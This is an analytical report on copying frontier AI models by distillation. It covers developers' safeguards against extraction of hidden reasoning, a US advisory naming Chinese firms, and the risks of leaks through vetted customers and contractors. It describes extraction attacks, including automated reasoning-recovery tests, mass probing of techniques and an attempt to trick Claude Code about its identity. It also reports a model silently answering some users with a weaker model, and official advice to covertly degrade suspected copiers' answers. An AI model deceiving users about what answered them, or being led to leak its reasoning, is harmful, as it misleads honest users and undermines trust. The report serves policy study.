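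Anthropic's systems can require an identity check after they detect signs of abuse, such as resale or use from China, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. This is the closest thing to vetting among the defences the company described in September. Because the check comes after the customer already has access, someone copying a model may have collected a lot of its output by the time Anthropic becomes suspicious.

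The reported fall reflects the combined effect of all these defences, so nobody can tell from it how much the identity checks contributed. The technical controls probably contributed most. IBTimes UK reports that the fall in reasoning tokens followed the introduction of new classifiers, and Anthropic attributes the improvement to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic achieved the reduction while the service was still open to the public. If the figures are right, a developer can cut the extraction of reasoning at least tenfold without vetting its customers in advance.

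Anthropic has better data on this question. It could compare how much of Fable 5.1's reasoning was extracted by copiers through accounts opened just before 31 August and through those opened just after. A large difference would suggest that the check on encrypted reasoning was the cause. It could also look at what happened to a campaign after Anthropic demanded identity documents from some of the accounts.

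Anthropic applies the check on encrypted reasoning to everyone who uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, although all Mythos 5.2 users have passed its vetting. A copier that gets through the vetting faces the same obstacle to extracting reasoning as a member of the public. Vetting can still limit how many ordinary answers a copier gets, but the October figure doesn't measure this.

### What the defences cost

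Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens in paid traffic. As a rough guide, a trillion tokens at Mythos 5.2 prices would bring in between $8 million and $40 million, depending on the split between input and output. Giving up such sales makes Anthropic's concern about copying more credible, though the company would also lose money if a cheap copy took its customers.

Honest developers have had to change their software. Many programs alter earlier parts of a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as updating the time in the instructions or replacing old messages with a summary to save space. On the affected models, either change can now produce an error. Anthropic offers other ways to do most of these things. The simplest kind of summary, which carries over no earlier reasoning, still works without changes. A developer who lets the API remove the reasoning instead may pay for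 many more output tokens, because the model no longer has its earlier reasoning to draw on.

Anthropic's classifier also blocks some legitimate requests, and users can be charged for them, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%, or fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. These mistakes can still make up a large share of the requests it blocks. If honest customers sent 10 million requests and copiers sent 10,000, a rate of 0.1% would mean blocking 10,000 honest requests. Even if the classifier caught every request from copiers, half of the requests it blocked would be legitimate. Clubic also reported that Anthropic acknowledges it doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new techniques.

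### The silent downgrades in Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed a different safeguard when it released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to the model's 319-page safety document, some requests related to advanced AI development would be answered by a less capable model without the user being told. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) reports that researchers objected, including Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai. Howard argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down self-improving AI, it should stop using its own best model for frontier AI work and let everyone else use it.

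The next day Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. It kept the restriction, citing its ban on using Claude to create competing AI systems and a wish to protect the American lead in chips and the software that runs on them.

The dispute was about what Fable would help people build. Most of the ordinary-looking requests that copiers send wouldn't trigger this safeguard. The safeguard may still hinder copiers, because they often want help with AI development too. Alibaba used Claude to collect reasoning and to help develop its training infrastructure, and Zhipu had it write training tasks and build tests for them.

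If a weaker model answers without notice, someone trying to copy the strongest model may train on the weaker model's reply by mistake. An honest researcher may publish a wrong result for the same reason. Anthropic's visible notice protects the researcher, but it also lets a copier identify and discard the weaker model's replies.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt, adapting their methods as they went. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* adds that OpenAI used six attacking models, and that success at extracting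 the reasoning for a current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

As with Anthropic's controls, these gains don't depend on knowing the customer. OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards between the two tests, so it is unclear from the figures which change mattered more. Even a 0.2% success rate could be useful to a very large campaign. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million requests a day, it would yield almost 6,000 traces a day if OpenAI didn't notice the failed attempts. Copiers can also test techniques before starting a large campaign. Anthropic found that one laboratory had tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and had then based a larger campaign on the few that worked.

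OpenAI looks for such campaigns and acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to OKDIARIO. That number may reflect how many copiers there are, how easily they open new accounts or how hard OpenAI is looking, so it doesn't measure success.

OpenAI also studied how much access to the hidden reasoning helps someone copy a model. It trained two versions of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what an ordinary customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it was ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the other version did better at smaller budgets. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning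 may limit how much hacking ability passes to a copy. But its results also suggest that a copier can get a good deal of that ability from the answers and summaries every approved customer receives.

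## What official and press investigations have documented

Developers can see the requests that reach their systems, but they can't normally see what a copier does with the replies. American officials and Reuters journalists have investigated this. The NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released the most detailed official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, on 8 September 2026 as joint advisory AA26-251A. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

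According to the agencies, the companies deliberately spread their requests over several routes. They use the developers' own APIs, cloud companies that host the models, and aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models through one account and strip out information about the user. They also use transfer stations, and they buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams, which saves money too. When a provider blocks one route, software moves the requests to another.

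The agencies ask American developers to do three things immediately: look for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use; subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers; and share what they find with other developers, cloud companies and aggregators. The agencies also recommend stronger identity verification, though not as one of these immediate steps, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

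The second request is the most contentious. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know it. Three months earlier, Anthropic had apologised for doing something similar to users of Fable 5. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a developer can do that only if it knows which customers they are. Vetting would help, since a developer has less reason to degrade a heavy user's answers if it knows that the user is a hospital chain.

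### The list of copied models

The agencies name particular teacher models for each company. The table gives a selection, with Help Net Security's account of the Z.AI entry.

| Company | Period | Some of the teachers listed | What the company improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 | The R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 | The Kimi K2 and K3 models |
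| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Coding and customer service in Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | The M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding and agentic work in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

All the teacher models that the agencies list for the first five companies, and the two reported for Z.AI, were either sold to the public or free to download. The closest to a restricted model is Fable 5, which Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* describes as Anthropic's way of bringing some of Mythos's capabilities to the public.

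This agrees with Anthropic's report that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos, but the added support is limited because only the entries for Moonshot and Z.AI cover a time when a vetted-only Claude model existed to copy. The periods for DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun end before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first customers in April 2026.

Most of the twelve teacher models listed for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 didn't exist when DeepSeek published the original versions in December 2024 and January 2025. Later versions explain part of this, because DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names and released V3.2 in December 2025, after all twelve had come out. But the agencies date the copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until the end of September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be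 wrong.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so vetting customers could not have kept it from Moonshot. The list also has separate entries for "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", the official name and nickname of one image generator. An image generator is an unlikely source of training data for mathematics or software engineering. Some of these names may come from the menu of an internal system that gave Moonshot's staff access to many American models. If so, they show which models staff could use, and Moonshot may not have trained on all of them.

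The most consequential claim is that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July. Because of the June suspension, Fable had been on sale for only about 25 days in total by July 23. That was long enough to collect a lot of data, since by Anthropic's count Moonshot averaged at least 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude between May and July. But it left little time to affect more than the last stage of training for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

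### Is copying the core of their strategy?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Scale alone can't establish this, because DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion copied tokens would have been less than a thousandth of that.

Billions of tokens matter much more in post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to reason at length or carry out particular tasks. The 800,000 long traces in the earlier example totaled only 6.4 billion tokens. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, draws the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects that obstacles to distillation will affect post-training for intermediate releases, while limits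 on computing power will affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. The agencies' claim is plausible if it means that copying supplies much of these companies' post-training data, but they haven't published the evidence needed to support it as a claim about everything the companies do.

The agencies have published little evidence. The only footnote in the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot cites DeepSeek's technical report, the source of the well-known $5.6 million training cost. The agencies call that figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's report had said the figure covered only the final training run, and that the agencies made no estimate of their own.

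Some of the advisory repeats what Anthropic had already disclosed, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so it can't count as independent confirmation. Other details are new, including that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. The agencies presumably learned these details from other developers or from intelligence, and outsiders have to decide how far to trust them. The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role, assessing only that the government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

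### What Chinese researchers have written themselves

Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents published by Chinese organisations. Its investigation, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026), concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with companies building software to automate it and specialists preparing the training material.

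In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to organise such work.

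This is better evidence than an accusation because the people who did the copying describe it, but it is evidence of a milder practice. They openly named their teacher models, which were all on general sale, and a set of 10,750 examples is tiny compared with the campaigns Anthropic describes. Published documents will also underrepresent whatever people would rather hide. Reuters didn't report how many of the 300 documents involved American models, so the review establishes that the practice exists in several kinds of organisation but not how common it is.

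Reuters stressed that distillation isn't illegal and can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had conceded part of this in April, saying that foreign actors couldn't replicate the full capabilities of American models and instead made similar ones to sell at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

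People close to the dispute disagree about how much copying has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In October 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. SCSP compiled disclosures and did not measure any traffic itself. In one of those disclosures, from June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to operators linked to Alibaba. The report's headline total of 44.8 million exchanges therefore also comes from Anthropic's evidence, and it is far below the 190 million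 that Anthropic had reported by September. SCSP labels the figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

SCSP also charts the two countries' best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing happened before or early in the campaigns the agencies describe, and the gap widened again while the campaigns continued. This fits the view of the two people who called distillation one factor among several. But earlier copying could have gone unnoticed, and without copying the gap might have widened further. SCSP cautions that such data can't separate Chinese engineering gains from the effects of distillation.

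### Replies from China

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

Moonshot had already answered the accusation about Kimi K3 in July, telling China's National Business Daily that the model's gains came from original changes to its architecture. That may be true even if Moonshot also trained on Claude's replies, since architecture and training data can both improve a model. The same month, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism", said the American threats had no factual or legal grounds, and threatened countermeasures, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. A commentary from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai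 attributes the campaign against distillation to American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

Chinese officials were less combative in private. When Commerce Department staff raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, Reuters reported. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data.

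### Threats and penalties

The main threat is the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts a company's access to American technology. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert campaigns amounting to theft.

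Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the administration still hadn't listed any of the companies over distillation by mid-October. Instead, since 19 November, it has required certain data centres outside the United States to have a licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China. Operators already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule applies whether or not a Chinese company has copied anything, so it gives no company a reason to stop copying.

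It also makes the effect of the developers' safeguards harder to isolate. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from 26 November, cites unnamed sources who said Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the computing rule could push the release into 2027. Another said safeguards had slowed Moonshot as well. These are the first reports from the copiers' side that the defences are slowing them down, but each claim comes from one anonymous source. The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI had described by then were mostly technical controls, not vetting.

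### Which accounts stricter vetting would have refused

In principle, stricter vetting would have refused nearly all the hosted access that the agencies describe. Anthropic would immediately reject an application in DeepSeek's own name, so the effect of stricter vetting depends on whether it would have revealed who was behind each account. The agencies' summary doesn't break down the requests by route, so readers can't calculate each route's share from it.

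Vetting should work best against accounts that copiers open in bulk under invented names, like the roughly 24,000 that Anthropic counted in February. It is less effective against aggregators, because an aggregator may be a genuine business that would pass a check, and its users stay hidden from the developer unless the developer requires it to identify them.

Shared subscriptions are even harder to screen out. SecureWorld reports that the agencies singled out StepFun for organising its access around pools of employees' accounts. A passport and a selfie would confirm that each employee exists, but to refuse them, the developer would also have to find out where they live and whom they work for, and catch those who lie about it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that grey-market sellers had created a new evasion business in response to every control American companies had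 added, including live biometric checks.

The university researchers in the Reuters review would be harder to detect from their usage, because they needed only about 5,000 answers, which one genuine account can supply without looking unusual. But they would be easier to screen out with an application form that asked whether the customer trains models, since they published what they had done and might well have answered honestly.

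A company that is refused access to one developer's models can also copy another's. One of Reuters' sources said that as data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to get, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models, the latest of which had become attractive for that purpose. Even perfect vetting by two developers would do little to stop a company that could learn nearly as much from a third developer's public model.

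## How outputs can leave through approved customers

A company can apply honestly under its own name, pass vetting, and still end up supplying a rival with training data. It might train a model itself, for example, or a rival might buy the company. Most documented cases involve models on general sale. The exception is the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### Customers that train their own models

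Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, had official access to Claude. It spent months training its coding models directly on Claude's outputs, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which relays reporting by The Information. After Anthropic revoked that access in January 2026, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and Blackbox AI, an intermediary coding service. These are allegations, and the reports don't establish how much xAI collected or how much its models improved.

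The evidence that xAI used OpenAI's models to train its own is stronger. Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). The Decoder reports that he told the court xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called this industry standard. People rarely admit this kind of violation under oath unless it happened, but "partially" could mean anything from a few hundred examples to a few million.

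WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) notes that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to train competing systems on Claude's outputs. OpenAI has a similar rule and says that xAI does too. It can be hard to decide which systems count as "competing". A bank that trains a small model to sort its customers' complaints is hardly a rival to Anthropic, but it could later sell that model to other banks. The terms also bind only those who agreed to them. If a customer sells its saved replies, the developer can pursue the customer for breach of contract, but not the buyer.

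It can also be hard to tell training from ordinary use. xAI's staff used Claude to speed up their development work, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. A programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug is using it as intended, but an employer that stores the request and the fix also has a training example. Benchmarking raises the same problem, because testing a rival's model leaves the tester with hard questions and the model's answers. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access over benchmarking, according to the website The State of AI.

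No public report names a customer of Anthropic's or OpenAI's cyber programmes as having trained a model on the restricted outputs, but a customer would be well placed to do so without being noticed.

### Products that pass replies on

Much of xAI's use of Claude went through Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers. Cursor was Anthropic's customer, but some of Cursor's users worked for xAI, Anthropic's competitor. In January, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told his staff that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. He wrote that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing this new policy "for all its major competitors". VentureBeat reports that Cursor was pivotal to the discovery. A developer that sells through an intermediary depends on it to help enforce its rules. If xAI's engineers did then move to Blackbox AI, Anthropic would have needed that company's cooperation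 as well.

The restricted programmes leave less room for this, at least at Anthropic, whose rules bar approved firms from passing raw output to their clients. A patch and a two-page report are much poorer training material than the hundred steps that led to them. OpenAI's partner programme may be more exposed, since approved vendors can build Daybreak access into the products they sell. There is no publicly documented case of a copier collecting outputs this way from either programme.

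### When a rival buys the customer

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, one of OpenAI's distributors, on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February, so Cursor now belonged to the same group as a company that had admitted to breaking OpenAI's terms. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. It wrote that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, given its experience of Musk's companies "violating contracts". It cited xAI, and also Twitter, which it said had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it.

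OpenAI could do this because its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. Without such a clause, a developer may have to keep serving a customer it would not have approved under the new owner.

Even with the clause, SpaceX would have owned a customer with live access for 90 days, as long as the copier in the earlier example took to collect 6.4 billion tokens. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for, so that developers who relied on its models in Cursor had time to adjust. It refused to supply future models in the meantime, which limited any copying to models already on sale. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after the cut-off by paying OpenAI directly. The models' replies would still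 have appeared inside software that SpaceX controlled.

Cutting off a customer's access also doesn't remove the replies it already has. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years. Any replies Cursor had kept would normally go to the new owner with the rest of the business, subject to any promises Cursor had made to its users.

SpaceX never lost access. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement under which Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the deal includes stronger protections for how OpenAI's models and their outputs are used. Constantin adds that OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams.

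Neither company has described those protections. If OpenAI has found a reliable way to stop a competitor from training on outputs that pass through its own product, the method would be useful for restricted access generally. But OpenAI may have decided that the sales were worth the risk. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's hypothesis that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public.

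Anthropic had acted much faster in June 2025, when OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, another coding tool. It cut Windsurf's access to Claude on less than five days' notice. According to The State of AI, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. Cutting access before a sale closes gives the buyer little time to collect outputs, but it can also affect users unnecessarily. Windsurf's users were cut off because of OpenAI's planned purchase, which later fell through.

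Anthropic did the opposite with Cursor. Within hours of OpenAI's notice in August, another co-founder, Tom Brown, said Anthropic would increase the computing power it devoted to Claude in Cursor. Seven months earlier, it had cut off xAI, which by August had the same parent company as Cursor. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month according to Clubic. That gave it a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, though there is no evidence that this motivated the decision.

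In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, such as China. If a Chinese group buys a majority of a German software company, the German company loses its right to use Claude, and Anthropic doesn't have to judge the buyer's intentions. But Anthropic has to find out about the sale, and the rule doesn't cover an investor with 45%, who may still have a board seat and considerable influence. It also doesn't cover American rivals such as SpaceX, so Anthropic has to decide about them one at a time.

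### Outsiders with an insider's login

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a few people in a private online forum started using it without permission. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web describes the forum as a Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models. The users gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

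The users who accessed Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past practices, which they knew about from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond it.

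The reported leak came through one of Anthropic's suppliers, not through any of the fifty or so organisations it had approved as customers, so stricter checks on customers wouldn't have prevented it.

Bloomberg's source said the group hadn't used Mythos for cybersecurity, and the reports don't mention anyone training a model. Still, two weeks is long enough to collect a small training set. The *s1* experiment used a thousand long replies, which would be about 71 a day. Collecting 6.4 billion tokens in the same time would have taken more than 450 million a day, which should have been easy to notice on a contractor's account.

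The group still had access when Bloomberg published, so Anthropic either hadn't noticed the intrusion or hadn't managed to stop it. Its statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests it hadn't noticed. This makes Anthropic's later finding that nobody had tried to distil Mythos Preview somewhat less reassuring. If a few outsiders could use the model for two weeks without being caught, someone collecting only a few dozen replies a day to copy it might also have gone unnoticed.

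David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is plausible, although this leak didn't come from a partner. He added that if a random Discord forum could get in, China must already have done so. That doesn't follow, because the forum happened to have a member with a contractor's login, and Lindner offered no evidence that anyone in China had one.

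The newer rules on keys and logins make credentials harder to steal or reuse, but they are less effective against an authorized user who chooses to let others use the model.

### Saved conversations

A copier can also buy replies that someone else has collected, as SenseTime did when it bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, Tom's Hardware, 2026) calls such purchases "an elusive vector" compared with direct attacks, which may be simple enough to stop. The buyer needs no account that the developer could ban. The seller does have an account, but all its requests may have been genuine.

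Bought conversations are less useful to a copier than ones it has designed itself. Most will involve tasks the student model can already do, and they will usually contain only a summary of the teacher's reasoning. But a buyer with enough conversations can pick out the difficult ones, and choosing examples well mattered a great deal in *s1* and *LIMO*.

Publication could spread the outputs much further. OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, shows how easily one group's stored replies can become training data for anyone. DeepSeek lost little because it had already released R1's weights. But if a customer posted a large set of replies from a restricted model, every rival could train on them, and the developer couldn't take them back.

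No sale or publication of a large set of Mythos or GPT-Cyber replies is publicly known. Customers of these programmes have an unusually good reason to keep their logs private. A bank's conversations with Mythos, for example, may list ways to break into the bank. That reason is weaker once the bank has repaired the flaws, and for researchers who test open-source software, since the flaws they find are in someone else's code and often become public anyway.

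### Contracts that allow distillation

A developer can also sell the right to distil its model. Apple reportedly has this right for Google's Gemini models, but the companies haven't published the contract. A licensed customer may get better training material than an unauthorised copier could, including the model's full output probabilities.

The main danger for restricted access is that outsiders may copy the student model. If the customer installs it on phones, a determined outsider may be able to extract the file. If the customer sells access to it through an API, a rival can distil the student instead of the teacher. A model distilled from the student will usually be worse, but it may still have abilities that the developer was trying to withhold. A careful licence would specify where the student may run and who may use it. The published rules of the cyber programmes don't include any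 such licence.

A genuine customer with secure computers may also extract an amount or kind of information it isn't entitled to. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) calls this the "trusted-but-over-authorized" case and proposes a protected counter that the customer can't reset. If the contract allows 100 releases of sensitive information, such as the model's internal probabilities, the system blocks the 101st, even if the customer restores its software to an earlier state to restart the count.

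This is one engineer's draft. It doesn't restrict ordinary replies, which are all that most approved customers get, and Das acknowledges that a customer with a legitimate right to collect those replies can still train on them.

### Why a genuine customer is harder to catch

Anthropic could identify the Chinese campaigns it disclosed in February partly because they didn't resemble ordinary use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, the prompts stood out in volume, structure and focus. Copying inside a large approved customer may not stand out. If a company uses a trillion tokens and someone inside it collects 6.4 billion of them to copy the model, the copying makes up 0.64% of the company's traffic. The company's total use probably varies by more than that from week to week.

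The company may not need to send any extra requests. If its staff already use the model for difficult work, it can save the model's replies and pick out the best ones later. The developer couldn't tell this customer from one that deletes everything unless it inspected the customer's own storage or found traces of its model's outputs in another finished model. With zero data retention, the developer doesn't have its own copies of the replies for comparison.

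Much of the information in the cases above came from outside the developer's monitoring. Musk gave his evidence in court, Bloomberg revealed the forum's use of Mythos Preview, and Cursor helped expose xAI's use of Claude. Copying by a customer that nobody sues and no journalist investigates could easily remain unknown.

### More customers, more chances of a leak

Every additional customer makes a leak somewhere more likely. Suppose each of n customers has the same probability p of leaking a useful amount of output in a year, and that the leaks are independent. The probability that none of them leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one leak is

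1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table shows this calculation for 20 customers, roughly the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview; for 50, roughly the size of Project Glasswing in April; and for 200, roughly its size after it expanded in June.

| Yearly chance that a given customer leaks | 20 customers | 50 customers | 200 customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

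If each customer has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, a leak that year is unlikely in a programme with 20 customers but likely in one with 200. The 1% is illustrative, because nobody has published a count of leaks from programmes like these. The true figure could easily be ten times lower or several times higher. It also differs between customers. A company with 5,000 users has many more people who could leak than a company with five, and a company that trains its own models has more to gain from copying.

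Leaks at different customers are probably not independent, either. Several customers may rely on the same contractor or cloud service, and a single break-in there could expose them all. In the extreme case, where 50 customers can leak only through one shared contractor with a 1% chance of a break-in, the chance of any leak is 1% instead of 39%, but a leak affects all 50. Copiers also link the customers' risks, because a copier that fails to recruit someone at one company can try the next, and will naturally look for the weakest.

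A leak may matter for much less than a year, because a rival gains little from it once a similar model is on general sale. If each customer has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak during the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview was about 0.7%. For Mythos Preview's first 50 customers, over the 63 days before Fable 5 came out, it was about 8%. On these assumptions, a short preview for a small group looks fairly safe, but a permanent programme with hundreds of members doesn't.

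A leak also has to be large enough to help train a student model. Screenshots on Discord and a single stolen exploit are both leaks, but neither would improve one much.

### What a known customer has to lose

The best defence of vetting is that it changes what a customer risks by copying. For a customer that weighs only its own interests, copying doesn't pay if

q × L > B,

where q is the chance that the developer finds out, L is what the customer would then lose, and B is what it would gain from the copied outputs. An anonymous account has almost nothing to lose except the cost of opening another. An approved hospital or bank could lose a tool that its security team depends on, face a lawsuit and damage its reputation. It has little to gain, because it doesn't sell AI models.

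A low chance of discovery weakens the deterrent. If q is 5%, the deterrent works only if the customer would lose more than 20 times what it would gain. That is probably true of the bank but may not be true of an AI start-up that could build a product on the copied outputs. A right to audit the customer's training records would raise q and is one of the few measures that could uncover a customer that only saves the replies to its normal requests. Usage caps work best on small customers. A firm that normally uses 50 million tokens a year couldn't collect 6.4 billion under any sensible cap, but a cap high enough for a company that uses a trillion wouldn't stop it from collecting that many.

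The dealings with Musk's companies partly support both sides. SpaceX accepted tighter rules on OpenAI's outputs and kept OpenAI's models in a product it had just bought for $60 billion, as a customer that values continued access would. But if The Information's report is right, xAI kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary after losing its official access. Losing approval is a serious penalty only if the customer can't regain access by another route. For Mythos, each new route would also have to pass vetting, so the penalty should be heavier.

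A change of owner can suddenly change a customer's incentive to copy. The same editor that gained little from copying as an independent company may gain a great deal once it belongs to a group that trains its own models. A developer therefore needs to know about a sale before it closes and to be able to withhold new models immediately.

The calculation also treats the customer as one decision-maker, but an individual employee or contractor may leak the outputs. The organisation stands to lose its access, which may matter less to the person sharing a login than impressing friends on a forum. Background checks and named users are better suited to that problem. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 named members of staff per organisation, so if an organisation's outputs turn up elsewhere, Anthropic has a short list of people to ask about.

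## High prices and premium subscriptions as a barrier

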